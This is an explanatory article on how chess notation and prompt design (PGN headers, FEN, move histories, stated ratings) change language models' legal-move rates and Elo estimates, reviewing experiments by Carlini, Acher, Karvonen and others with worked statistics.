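# How prompt format changes the chess strength of language models

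## How a chess game is turned into text, and how strength is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies build these models for writing, coding and conversation, but the training text also contains many recorded chess games, so a model given the start of a game can often write a plausible next move. In the tests discussed here, the model receives text rather than a physical or graphical board, so someone has to write the game down for it. There are at least half a dozen ways to do that, and the choice can affect how often the model plays a legal move, how good its moves are and what rating it gets.

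The notation used for a position does not affect a chess engine, a program specialised for chess, because two notations for the same position give it the same board. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, keeps an exact board in memory and searches millions of move sequences before it recommends a move. Google put such engines well ahead of every general-purpose model in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced its Game Arena for matches between models. Testers therefore use engines as opponents for language models and as judges of their moves.

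### One opening, written six ways

Chess notation names each square with a letter from a to h for the file, counted from White's left, and a digit from 1 to 8 for the rank, counted from White's side. In one common opening, White moves the king's pawn to e4, Black answers with a pawn to e5, and White moves the knight from g1 to f3. Players on the chess server Lichess have reached this position in about 816 million games, according to Chessiverse's *King's Knight Opening*.

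The usual file format for whole games is PGN, Portable Game Notation. Steven J. Edwards coordinated the standard, whose text is in *PGN Reference* (1994). A PGN record can open with a header, a block of bracketed lines about the game, and the moves come after it:

```
[Event "Casual Game"]
[Site "London ENG"]
[Date "2026.01.15"]
[Round "-"]
[White "Smith, Anna"]
[Black "Jones, Peter"]
[Result "*"]
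[BlackElo "1750"]
[WhiteElo "1820"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 *
```

The first seven lines are mandatory for archived games, in that order, and the two ratings are optional. The asterisk marks a game still in progress, and 1-0, 0-1 or 1/2-1/2 replaces it when the game ends. The result also appears in the header, so someone reading from the top learns the result before seeing any moves. A prompt that uses a full PGN header therefore has to include something in the result line while the game is still going on. The standard also bars illegal moves from the move section, so well-formed PGN files contain only legal moves.

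Without the header and the final asterisk, a bare move list remains:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3
```

These moves are in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which names the piece and its target square. Pawns get no letter, x marks a capture, + a check and # a checkmate. SAN is compact because it usually omits the starting square, so a reader needs to know the position to tell that the knight in "Nf3" came from g1. The writer also needs to know the position, to tell whether a move is ambiguous. If knights on c3 and g1 can both go to e2, the move must be written Nce2 or Nge2. But if a black bishop pins the c3 knight to the white king, only the g1 knight can legally move there, and Ne2 is correct.

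Move lists also differ in how they number moves. In strict PGN, Black's moves have no number unless a comment interrupts the list. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on training strong models with weaker ones as supervisors, includes two sample chess prompts that number both players' moves. An opening in that style reads `1. e4 1... e5 2. Nf3 2...`, and the number at the end makes Black's reply the obvious continuation.

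Engines usually receive moves in UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface, the protocol that connects engines to other chess software:

```
e2e4 e7e5 g1f3
```

The *Universal Chess Interface (UCI)* specification represents each move as a start square followed by a target square. White's kingside castling is the king's move, e1g1, and promotion to a queen adds a q, as in e7e8q. The start square always identifies which piece moves, but the text doesn't name that piece or mark captures or checks.

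FEN, Forsyth–Edwards Notation, drops the moves and records the position they led to:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The first field describes the board from rank 8 down to rank 1, with a slash between ranks. Capital letters stand for White's pieces and lowercase letters for Black's. A digit counts consecutive empty squares, so `4p3` means four empty squares, a black pawn on e5 and three more empty squares. Next come the side to move (b for Black), the castling rights (both players still have them on both sides) and a dash, because no pawn has just made a double step that would allow an en passant capture. The 1 counts half-moves (moves by one player) since the last capture or pawn move and is used for the fifty-move draw rule. The 2 is the move number.

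The last fields keep a trace of how the game went. The order 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4 produces exactly the same board, but under the 1994 standard its FEN ends in `b KQkq e3 0 2`, because the latest move was a double pawn step. (Some newer software omits the e3 unless a capture there is actually possible.)

A tester can also draw the board in plain characters, an ASCII board:

```
8  r n b q k b n r
7  p p p p . p p p
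6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . p . . .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R N B Q K B . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

Or a program can put the position into words:

> It is Black's turn. White has a king on e1, a queen on d1, rooks on a1 and h1, bishops on c1 and f1, knights on b1 and f3, and pawns on a2, b2, c2, d2, e4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on e8, a queen on d8, rooks on a8 and h8, bishops on c8 and f8, knights on b8 and g8, and pawns on a7, b7, c7, d7, e5, f7, g7 and h7. Both players may still castle on either side. No en passant capture is available. The halfmove clock is 1 and the move number is 2.

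Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a template of this sort to turn FEN strings into English without losing any field. An ordinary description such as "White has developed a knight and is attacking the e5 pawn" conveys the point of the last move, but nobody could set up the board from it, which is why Hu and colleagues call free description ambiguous and lossy.

| Form | What is in the text | What the reader has to work out |
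|---|---|---|
| PGN with header | Every move in order, the players, sometimes their ratings | Where the pieces stand now |
| Bare SAN moves | Every move in order | Where the pieces stand, and each move's start square |
| UCI moves | Start and target square of every move | Where the pieces stand, which piece moved, any capture or check |
| FEN | Pieces, side to move, castling and en passant rights, two counters | The earlier moves, and the exact squares behind the digits |
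| ASCII board | One character for every square | The earlier moves, and also the side to move and castling rights unless the tester adds them |
| Templated prose | The same as FEN, square by square | The earlier moves, and which pieces share a line |

Text formats for chess differ mainly in whether they record the moves played, as PGN does, or the current position, as FEN does. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (Junkin and Nathanson, 2025) defines $\mathcal{G}$ as the function that turns a move list into a position. Many move lists lead to the same position, so $\mathcal{G}$ has no inverse and the PGN cannot be recovered from the FEN. A model that chooses a move from PGN has to compute $\mathcal{G}$ and then pick a move for the resulting position, while a model given FEN only has to pick the move. Junkin and Nathanson infer that PGN is the harder input, though they present this as an intuition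 rather than a proof.

FEN does not record how many times a position has occurred, which matters because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. It does record castling rights, en passant and the fifty-move count, so a perfect player would need the earlier moves only to track repetition. A language model's play, unlike a perfect player's, may also depend on the kinds of text it was trained on.

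### Why the wording can change the move

Language models read and write tokens, which are short strings of characters. A move such as Nf3 may be one token or several, and token boundaries in a FEN string often don't match meaningful units of the chess notation. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a document, and the training procedure adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the first stage of GPT-4's training as learning to predict the next token in a document.

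Applied to a game record, next-token prediction amounts to estimating

$$P(m_t \mid m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_{t-1}),$$

the probability of move $m_t$ given all the moves before it. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log P$ of the move that the player made. A model that gave that move a probability of 0.5 pays 0.69, and one that gave it 0.05 pays 3.0. Nothing in the penalty refers to winning. If the player in the document blundered, the blunder is the right answer.

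Junkin and Nathanson conclude that a model trained this way can be no better than the players it imitates. That holds for a model that reproduces their play faithfully, including their mistakes. It is less clear for a model that always plays the most likely move, because it would avoid a mistake that one player in ten makes.

During a game, the model continues the text it is given, as it did in training, so its move depends on which documents the prompt resembles. A PGN header with the names of two masters looks like the top of a tournament record, where good moves tend to follow. A move list in which both players have already given away a queen looks like a beginners' game, where the most likely continuation may well be another bad move, even if the model could have found a better one with a different prompt. After a lone FEN string, the continuation depends on what usually appears next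 to FEN strings on the web, which could be a puzzle solution, engine output or another FEN.

This also suggests that the choice of text should matter more as a game goes on. Training data contains a huge number of games that begin 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, in almost any notation. By move 25, most games have reached a position that no document contains, so the model has to work out the position from the text alone.

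How far any of this explains real results depends on what the training data contained, which companies seldom publish. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper, says in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games by players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher (roughly a good club player; the Elo scale is explained below). It adds that these games record the moves as played, not the best moves. To test models on chess puzzles, the researchers kept to the format of the training data and rewrote every puzzle as the full list of moves leading up to it, although a FEN would have been far shorter. In one printed example, an easy puzzle rated 695, Black captures a rook with check on move 22. The prompt gives all the moves up to that point and ends with "22...".

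The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, suggested that this statement probably helps explain why only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess at the time. The explanation does seem only partial. OpenAI did not say how many games it used, so the share of chess in the data is unknown. The statement also concerns GPT-4, whereas the discussion began with the play of an older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Still, the statement shows that at least one major model learned from a filtered set of fairly strong games in one particular notation, which is a concrete reason to expect that model to play better with that notation than with others.

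### Completion, chat and reasoning models

A completion model continues the text it receives, with nothing added before or after that text. If the text is half a PGN record, the model continues the record. In November 2024, Willison described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as OpenAI's last remaining completion model.

A chat model starts out the same way, and its makers then train it further to answer messages in a conversation. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide the training. A chat model receives the chess prompt as a message in a conversation. Even if the message contains a perfect PGN record, the full text is a dialogue in which someone asks for a chess move, so the most natural continuation is a helpful reply, which can be a move with an explanation or a comment on the opening. Because both the surrounding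 text and the model's weights have changed, a difference in play between a completion model and a chat model does not by itself show which change was responsible.

A reasoning model is a chat model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In their benchmark, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues identify such models by their separate space for thinking. In principle, the input format matters less for a reasoning model because the model can convert the input itself. Given a move list, it can write out the board before it chooses a move, and given a FEN, it can list the pieces. Whether it does this correctly has to be tested.

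### The harness and elicitation

A language model playing chess only outputs text, such as "Nc6". A separate program, called the harness, builds the prompt, finds the move in the reply, checks that it is legal, updates the board and handles errors. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for code that people write around a model to keep it from making illegal moves, and shows that Gemini-2.5-Flash can write such code itself. After a few rounds of correction using feedback from the games, the code prevented all illegal moves in 145 different games.

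The benchmark in *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) shows how many decisions go into a harness. On each turn the model can ask for a drawing of the board, ask for the list of legal moves, or make a move in UCI notation. It never sees the earlier moves of the game. It has ten conversational exchanges in which to produce a move and three attempts at each exchange, and it loses the game if it runs out of either. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw. Another tester could reasonably show the history, withhold the legal moves or end the game at the first illegal move, and the result would be a different test that is still called "playing chess".

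Elicitation means choosing the prompt, examples, sampling settings and tools to bring out what a model can do. The examples are often few-shot examples, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs, placed before the real question. A model may have an ability that a given prompt fails to bring out, so a low score can reflect either weak play or poor elicitation. A score can also overstate the model's ability if the test harness supplies a list of legal moves, because working out which moves are legal is part of playing chess.

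### Elo ratings

The Elo scale expresses strength through the results that players get against one another. For a player with rating $R$ against an opponent with rating $R_i$, the expected score is

$$E_i(R) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}},$$

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A player rated 1800 who meets one rated 1600 has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76, which means 76 points from 100 games. Only the difference enters the formula. The same 200 points separate 800 from 600, and a rating means nothing until somebody fixes the scale with opponents of known strength.

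For language models those opponents are usually engines set to play below their full strength. Kolasani and colleagues used Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill levels. They put level 1 at about 250 on the scale of the site chess.com, with 125 more points for each further level. They treat these numbers as fixed and look for the rating $\hat{R}$ at which the model's expected total equals its actual total:

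$$\sum_i \left(S_i - E_i(\hat{R})\right) = 0,$$

with $S_i$ the result of game $i$.

Suppose a model plays 30 games against an engine rated 1000, winning seven, drawing one and losing 22. It scores 7.5 out of 30, or 25%, which corresponds to a rating of about 809. The method of Kolasani and colleagues also gives a standard error, here about 73 points, so the 95% interval extends roughly 144 points in either direction. They played 30 games per level, and a single match of that size is too small to distinguish a prompt that adds 50 points from one that adds nothing. The interval covers only chance variation in the game results. Any error in the engine's assumed rating shifts the model's estimated rating by the same amount, and using a different harness can change it further.

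### Other measures of play

An Elo rating summarizes whole games in one number and takes many games to estimate accurately. Testers also use a chess engine to evaluate single moves. Engines score a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means the player is about one pawn ahead. The centipawn loss of a move is the engine's score for the best available move minus its score for the move played. A lower average loss over a game or test set means better play.

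The measure has a known weakness, which is that 300 centipawns matter a great deal in an even position and very little in a won one. Kolasani and colleagues therefore convert centipawns into an estimated chance of winning, with a formula from Lichess:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,\cdot\,\text{cp}}} - 1\right).$$

By this formula, a drop from 0 to −300 centipawns lowers the win percentage by 25 points, while a drop from +1000 to +700 lowers it by fewer than five. A move that loses at least 30 points is a blunder, at least 20 a mistake, and at least 10 an inaccuracy. The chat model GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, and the reasoning model o4-mini, at its medium setting, blundered on 4.2%.

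Puzzle accuracy is the share of chess puzzles for which the model finds the correct move. A puzzle is a position with one clearly best continuation, and Lichess publishes a large collection with a difficulty rating for each. OpenAI's researchers scored only the first move, though some of their puzzles need several, so their measure is more lenient than one that requires the full solution. Scoring only the first move let them test 5,000 positions, which kept the sampling error below about 1.5 percentage points. However, puzzles are mostly tactical, and a model can do well on them and still lose games by gradually getting into bad positions or by losing track of the board.

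The illegal-move rate is the share of a model's proposed moves that break the rules. Junkin and Nathanson count these separately from text that is not a chess move at all, but other testers often combine the two. If the harness allows no second try, a model that errs on just 1% of its moves will forfeit about one game in three within 40 moves. Retries are of limited help, because a model that misreads a position once is likely to misread it again from the same prompt. Lou and colleagues report that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in the chess competition at Kaggle's Game Arena. A rating computed from such games would mostly measure how reliably the model kept track of the pieces, rather than how well it chose among legal moves.

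## Engine matches: PGN prompts and headers naming strong players

Prompts that look like game records became popular in September 2023. Grant Slatton (2023) had tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, hoping for about 1000 Elo. His prompts gave long instructions, described the board and had the model reason step by step before moving. GPT-4 still lost badly to an engine that searched only one half-move ahead.

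Zack Witten replied to Slatton with roughly the opposite advice: leave out the instructions, board descriptions and reasoning, and "stay close to a pure list of moves". On 18 September, Slatton reported trying this on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model OpenAI had just released, with a prompt that imitated the record of a grandmaster game. Slatton typed in Stockfish's moves by hand. The model beat Stockfish at level 4 (about 1700 Elo by Slatton's estimate), lost respectably at level 5 (about 2000) and never tried an illegal move. Slatton estimated the model's strength at around 1800 Elo. Others soon repeated the result. One ran the model through 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

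Slatton had changed the model and the prompt at the same time, so the whole jump can't be attributed to the prompt. Slatton mostly credited the model, believing that chat training had made GPT-4 worse at chess. A PGN prompt alone is not enough to make a model play well. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher (2023) gave one to text-davinci-003, an older completion model, which produced an illegal move in 72 of 73 games. The games lasted 12 moves on average.

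There is also some support for Witten's advice. Acher found more directive prompts ("You play a chess game…") less effective in early trials with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but gave no figures. Siu and Istead (2026) measured a milder case in *UniMaia*, where they had the same model predict the moves people played in tournament games. Adding English text about the game between the header and the move list reduced agreement with the human moves from 55% to 51%. Almost all of the loss came in the first five moves by each side.

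### Why a famous name might help

Nicholas Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, published a header that names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rates them 2900 and 2800 and gives the result as a draw. The version in Carlini's code, which Siu and Istead later reused, swaps the players and leaves out the result:

```
[White "Magnus Carlsen"]
[Black "Garry Kasparov"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
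[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4
```

The model continues this text with Black's move. The program then adds that move and White's next move to the list and sends the whole text again.

The case for the names follows from next-token prediction: a document about two of the best players in history should continue with the kind of moves that such players make. To put it more exactly, let $h$ be the header, $x$ the moves so far and $s$ the strength of the players. A model that has learned how strength shows up in game records would predict the next move $m$ by averaging over the possible strengths:

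$$P(m \mid h, x) = \sum_s P(s \mid h, x)\,P(m \mid s, x).$$

On this account, the header affects the move only by making strong players more probable. Suppose that in some position masters find the best move 80% of the time and beginners 20%. If the player is equally likely to be a master or a beginner, the model gives the best move a probability of 50%. If the header raises the probability of a master to 90%, the probability of the best move rises to 74%.

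The gain could easily be smaller in practice. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found that a model trained on game text estimates the players' skill from their moves, so the header should matter less as the game goes on. It should also matter less if the training data held few weak games. OpenAI kept only games by players rated 1800 or higher for GPT-4, but it has not said whether it did the same for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

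The header's effect on play also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Testers often set it to 0, so the model always writes the most likely token. In the example above, a best move with a probability of 50% was probably already the most likely one. The header would then raise its probability without changing what the model plays.

Carlini's explanation for the good play is that most games posted online are decent, so the most likely next move is usually decent too. This explanation doesn't depend on the header. On whether the names and ratings matter, Carlini answered "Actually not that much" and added that a blog post didn't call for an ablation. That is the impression of someone who had played a few dozen games against the model, and it shouldn't count as a test.

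A header naming strong players does not guarantee good moves. In one example with the same two names and ratings, Carlini opened with 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2, a joke opening known as the Bongcloud, in which White moves the king on the second move. Despite the 2800 rating in the header, the model answered 2... Ke7, one of the worst replies available. But Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, another top grandmaster, once played exactly this way against each other, so 2... Ke7 may well be what a record with such names would contain. The theory predicts that the model will play moves typical of such documents, which are not always good moves.

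### Acher's comparison of two headers

Acher ran a comparison as part of a larger set of 878 games, played on a budget of $100. Of these, 573 used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 179 used GPT-4, 73 used text-davinci-003 and 53 used the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. The 439 games relevant to headers are those that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played against Stockfish 16 from the normal starting position. Acher varied Stockfish's skill level, with estimated ratings from about 1300 to 2000, and had the model play both colours.

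The rating was calculated with the method FIDE, the International Chess Federation, uses for tournament performances, which adds a correction based on the percentage score to the opponents' average rating. With every illegal move counted as a lost game, the model scored 142 points (32%) over all 439 games, which gave it a rating of 1696.

GPT-4 tended to answer a PGN header with explanations, so Acher instead gave it a standing instruction that cast it as a top grandmaster, then sent the moves one message at a time. Its rating against Stockfish was 1305 Elo. Acher took the gap between GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as solid evidence that chat training makes a model worse at chess, but the evidence is weaker than that because the models also differ in other ways and received different prompts.

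For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the two headers and their results were as follows.

| | Original header | Altered header |
|---|---|---|
| Event | FIDE World Championship Match 2024 | Chess tournament |
| White | Carlsen, Magnus (2885) | MVL, Magnus (2737) |
| Black | Nepomniachtchi, Ian (2812) | Ivanchuk, Ian (2612) |
| Result line | 1-0 | 1-0 |
| Lines in the header | 17 | 9 |
| Games against Stockfish | 340 | 99 |
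| Elo at temperature 0, all games | 1742 | 1752 |
| Games with an illegal move | 51 (15%) | 19 (19%) |

The names in the altered header are hybrids. MVL is the usual abbreviation for the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, here with Carlsen's first name, and Vassily Ivanchuk has become Ian. The altered header also drops the grandmaster titles, the FIDE identity numbers and the time control. The model played just as well with it, and Acher concluded that there is no magic header, although opening the prompt with some PGN header is generally a good idea. (The 1742 may include the altered-header games, since Acher first gives it for all games at temperature 0. In that case the original header alone would come to about 1738.)

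Acher ran the altered header only at temperature 0, but about 101 of the games with the original header were at 0.8, and these included 29 of that header's 51 illegal games. At temperature 0, about 22 of 239 games with the original header were illegal (9%), compared with 19 of 99 with the altered header (19%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a hundred such tests.

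The altered header may have caused more illegal games, but the colour the model played could also explain the difference. The model was Black in 59 of the 70 illegal games, and Acher doesn't say how often it played Black under each header.

In most of those failures, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, instead of a move. This happened in 49 games, 16 of them with the altered header. Acher partly accepts the interpretation that the model was resigning, since it was nearly always Black and usually losing badly. However, both headers included the result line "1-0", so when the model played Black, it was continuing a document in which Black loses. By the theory behind using famous names, that line should matter at least as much as the names do. The test could not measure its effect because it was the same in both headers.

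### How large an effect 99 games could miss

A difference of 10 Elo points looks like no difference, but the games were too few to rule out a fairly large one. If a player scores a fraction $p$ of the points against opponents of known strength, the rating estimate is the opponents' rating plus $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$. Leaving draws aside, the score has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ after $n$ games. Multiplying this by the slope of the rating formula gives

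$$\text{SE}(\hat{R}) \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} \approx \frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With 99 games and a score of 38%, the standard error is 36 Elo points, so the 95% margin is about ±70. The margin changes little with the score, from 68 points at 50% to 75 at 30%. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a chess model that takes written instructions about style, gives the same ±70 for 100 games and ±30 for 1,000.

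The comparison between the headers is even less certain, because the original header's rating has its own margin of about ±45 on 239 games. Combining the two headers' margins gives roughly ±84 for the difference. Acher's result is therefore compatible with the altered header lowering the model's rating by 75 points or raising it by 95. A true effect of about 85 points would have had only an even chance of being statistically significant, and an effect of about 120 points would have had an 80% chance. Detecting a 50-point effect with that same 80% chance would take about 800 games with each header, and a 20-point effect would take about 5,000.

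Acher also warned that the Stockfish ratings are rough estimates made for another version of the engine. Errors in those ratings would mostly cancel out when comparing the headers if both groups of games had the same mix of Stockfish skill levels, but Acher doesn't report whether they did.

Even with more games, Acher's test could not have shown how much a strong header helps, because both headers describe strong grandmasters. Their stated ratings differ by only 148 points for White and 200 for Black, so if the model infers playing strength from the header, it would infer nearly the same strength from both. The test does address whether Carlsen's name has a special effect, and it probably doesn't, or at least not a very large one. Acher did not compare a strong header with a weak one, such as a header for two players rated 1200, or with a bare move list. Either change could affect the model's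 play considerably without showing up in these results.

### Prompts that state a rating

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *ChessGPT* by varying the stated rating. They used a language model of about 3 billion parameters that they had trained further on chess books, forum posts and millions of PGN games with ratings. They prompted it for moves at four stated levels and scored each move by how often it had led to wins in real games. Random moves score about 50 on this measure.

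The stated rating made no measurable difference to the model's score, which was 59.4 at a rating of 700–1000, 58.9 at 1200–1500, 59.6 at 1700–2000 and 59.8 at 2700–3000, each with an uncertainty of about 1 point. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned one average style of play for all levels, perhaps because the training did not put enough weight on the rating lines. The model was also less than 10 points better than random, which left little room for high and low stated ratings to produce different scores.

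A model can certainly learn to use a rating if its builders make the rating hard to overlook. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games, chosen so that every rating level had about the same number of games. Two special tokens, one for each player's rating, stand in front of every game. The token for a rating $k$ is a blend of a learned "weak" vector, which stands for 500 Elo, and a "strong" one, which stands for 3000:

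$$e_k = \gamma\,e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

A rating of 1100 is therefore 76% weak, and one of 2500 is 20% weak. Zhang and colleagues then tested several versions of Allie against people on Lichess. The basic version, which does no search, was given its opponent's rating as its own. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100 and at 2136 against players rated about 2500. A 1,400-point increase in the stated rating went with a gain of about 1,000 points in actual strength, and most of the shortfall was at the higher rating.

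The opponents changed along with the label, so this comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. A second version of Allie always carried a label of 2500 and always played its most likely move, whereas the basic version sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities. The second version did 124 points better against 2500-rated players, where the two versions had about the same label, and 665 points better against 1100-rated players, where their labels were far apart. Much of that larger gap probably came from the label.

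*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of changing opponents by using fixed positions. The researchers used Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves from the board and the players' rating bands, and changed only the band. Maia-2 chose the best move 14% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89% at 1800–1999. The gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only positions in which a higher rating changes the network's choice from a blunder to the best move. They also examined what the low setting does inside the network.

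Simple classifiers trained on Maia-2's internal state detected 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy at every rating level. Retraining only the network's last layer, which turns the internal state into a move, raised best-move accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14% to 83% on held-out positions. So a low stated rating had left most of the relevant knowledge in place and changed how the network used it. If language models behave similarly, a weak result under a prompt that suggests weak players would be little evidence of what the model could do with another prompt.

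Allie and Maia-2 both take the rating through a dedicated input. Siu and Istead's UniMaia takes it in ordinary English, which a language model encodes for a chess network. Its move probabilities shift fairly smoothly as the stated rating rises. Far below 600, the lowest rating in its training data, its play drifts back towards being stronger, so an extreme number in a prompt may not have an extreme effect. Badanin's model takes descriptions of style in ordinary English, and these can change its play a great deal. When a prompt asked for queenside castling, the share of games in which the model castled queenside rose from 13% to 94%. It also accepts "You are Magnus Carlsen in his prime", but a change in style doesn't show whether Carlsen's name makes the model any stronger.

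The closest thing to a rating test for a general-purpose language model is another comparison by Siu and Istead, again with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One header named Carlsen and Kasparov, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The other had question marks for names and gave the players' true ratings and the time control. On three sets of positions from ordinary Lichess games, the model matched the human move about 1 percentage point more often with the second header. In one set of almost 128,000 positions, the match rate rose from 52.5% to 53.7%, a gain far too large to be chance. On tournament games, where the players are generally stronger, the model did equally well with both headers.

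One would expect this pattern if the header pulls the model's moves towards those of the players it describes. It suggests that a lower stated rating makes this model play somewhat more like a weaker player. But Siu and Istead measured agreement with human moves, not move quality, and they changed the names and the time control along with the ratings. The one-point difference in agreement is also a net figure, so the model may have changed many more of its moves than that, some towards the human choice and some away from it.

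No one seems to have published a header test on a general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026. Siu and Istead chose the 2023 model because newer GPT models often produce illegal moves, for which they cite Carlini's September 2023 post. Nearly all the newer models are chat models, for which a header may work more like an instruction to play well than like the top of a game record.

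## Same position, different move history

Like the header, the moves in a game record carry information about who is playing. One way to find out how much they matter is to keep the position fixed and change the moves that led to it. Chess players call it a transposition when a different move order reaches the same position. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that engines store the positions they have searched, so they recognise a transposition and reuse the earlier result. A language model that reads PGN gets a different text for each move order, and it may continue them with different moves.

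### Carlini's puzzle test

Carlini tried this on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023 with puzzles from Lichess. The collection, which then held 3.5 million puzzles, gives each position only as a FEN, and Carlini thought the model played well only when it had the full game text. But each puzzle links to its source game, and Lichess publishes all its games. Carlini took roughly 0.1% of the games, found the puzzles that came from them and extracted the PGN for each one. This gave several thousand puzzles with their real move histories.

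To solve a puzzle, the model had to find every move of the solution while a program played the opponent's replies. An illegal move counted as a failure. The model solved one puzzle rated 2600 with a queen capture that looks like a blunder, but it failed some trivial ones.

Carlini then used a program called proofgame to give the same positions new histories. The program finds a legal sequence of moves that leads from the start of the game to a given position. The sequences are absurd. In Carlini's example, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away.

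With these histories the model was "only half as good" at the puzzles, although the pieces stood on the same squares and the right answers were the same. Carlini published this result as a graph in a blog post, without exact solving rates or the number of puzzles tested this way, so "half" is best read as a rough figure.

Training data may also confound the comparison. The real histories came from public games, some of which may have been in the model's training data along with the moves that followed, whereas the proof games almost certainly were not. The proof games are also both unusual and full of terrible moves. Carlini did not test a history that was unusual without being terrible, such as one in which both players move their knights out and back.

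Carlini knew of no other chess program whose play depends on the moves that led to a position. Programs that predict human moves can be designed to work this way. *Chessformer* (2026) notes that Allie, the Lichess-trained model with rating tokens, uses the game's full move history, while Maia and Maia-2 ignore it.

### Weak players or a lost board

Carlini offered two explanations. The model may infer from weak moves that the players are weak, and then predict the moves such players would make. Or the strange sequence may cause the model to track the pieces incorrectly, so that it chooses moves for a slightly wrong board.

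The model's reply to the Bongcloud, 2... Ke7, seems to be based on the kind of game the moves suggest. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are usually not playing a serious game, and their opponents tend to respond the same way. Only three moves had been played, so the model is unlikely to have lost track of the board. This is a single example, though, and it involves a well-known joke rather than weak play in general.

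A little arithmetic shows how quickly bad moves could outweigh a header. By Bayes' rule, each move $m$ changes the odds that a player is strong:

$$\frac{P(\text{strong}\mid x, m)}{P(\text{weak}\mid x, m)} = \frac{P(\text{strong}\mid x)}{P(\text{weak}\mid x)} \times \frac{P(m\mid \text{strong}, x)}{P(m\mid \text{weak}, x)},$$

where $x$ is the text before the move. Take the earlier example of a header that raises the probability of a master to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If masters leave their queen to a pawn once in 1,000 moves and beginners once in 20, one such move multiplies the odds by 1/50. The probability of a master drops to 15%, and that of the best move falls from 74% to 29%.

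The two explanations can both be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the model has inferred that the players are weak, it can still play well, and anything that makes it expect strong play should improve its moves. This won't help much if the model has lost track of the position.

### Karvonen's skill vector

Adam Karvonen tested the inferred-skill explanation in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, using two small transformers with 25 million and 50 million parameters. He trained them from scratch on 16 million Lichess games, written as PGN moves and read one character at a time. The text contained no ratings, so any information the models have about a player's skill comes from the moves.

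To look for that knowledge, Karvonen used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. A probe can only compute weighted sums, so its success shows that the model has already put the information into an accessible form. Karvonen first had a probe predict White's rating between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with only 215 for a probe on an untrained network, because most players in the data had similar ratings. A clearer test was to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. The probe classified 90.5% of these players correctly on the larger model and 69.3% on an untrained one.

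Karvonen then had the models play Stockfish's lowest level, about 1300 Elo, in games that began with 20 random moves (ten by each side, going by how the paper counts moves elsewhere). The models' scores fell sharply. To see whether they could still play well, Karvonen computed a skill vector, which is the average activation in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak players. Adding a multiple of this vector to a model's activations pushes it towards predicting strong play, without changing the text.

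| Score against Stockfish level 0 (5,000 games each) | 50M model | 25M model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6% | 49.6% |
| Normal start, skill vector added | 72.3% | 54.8% |
| 20 random moves | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| 20 random moves, skill vector added | 43.2% | 31.3% |

The vector restored about half of the lost score in both models. For the larger one, the drop corresponds to roughly 420 Elo points and the recovery to about 230. If the random moves had destroyed the model's representation of the board, changing the inferred skill could not have done this. From a normal start the vector added little, which Karvonen attributes to the training games, whose average rating of 1690 was already above the models' own level. But subtracting the vector cut the larger model's score from 69.6% to 11.9%.

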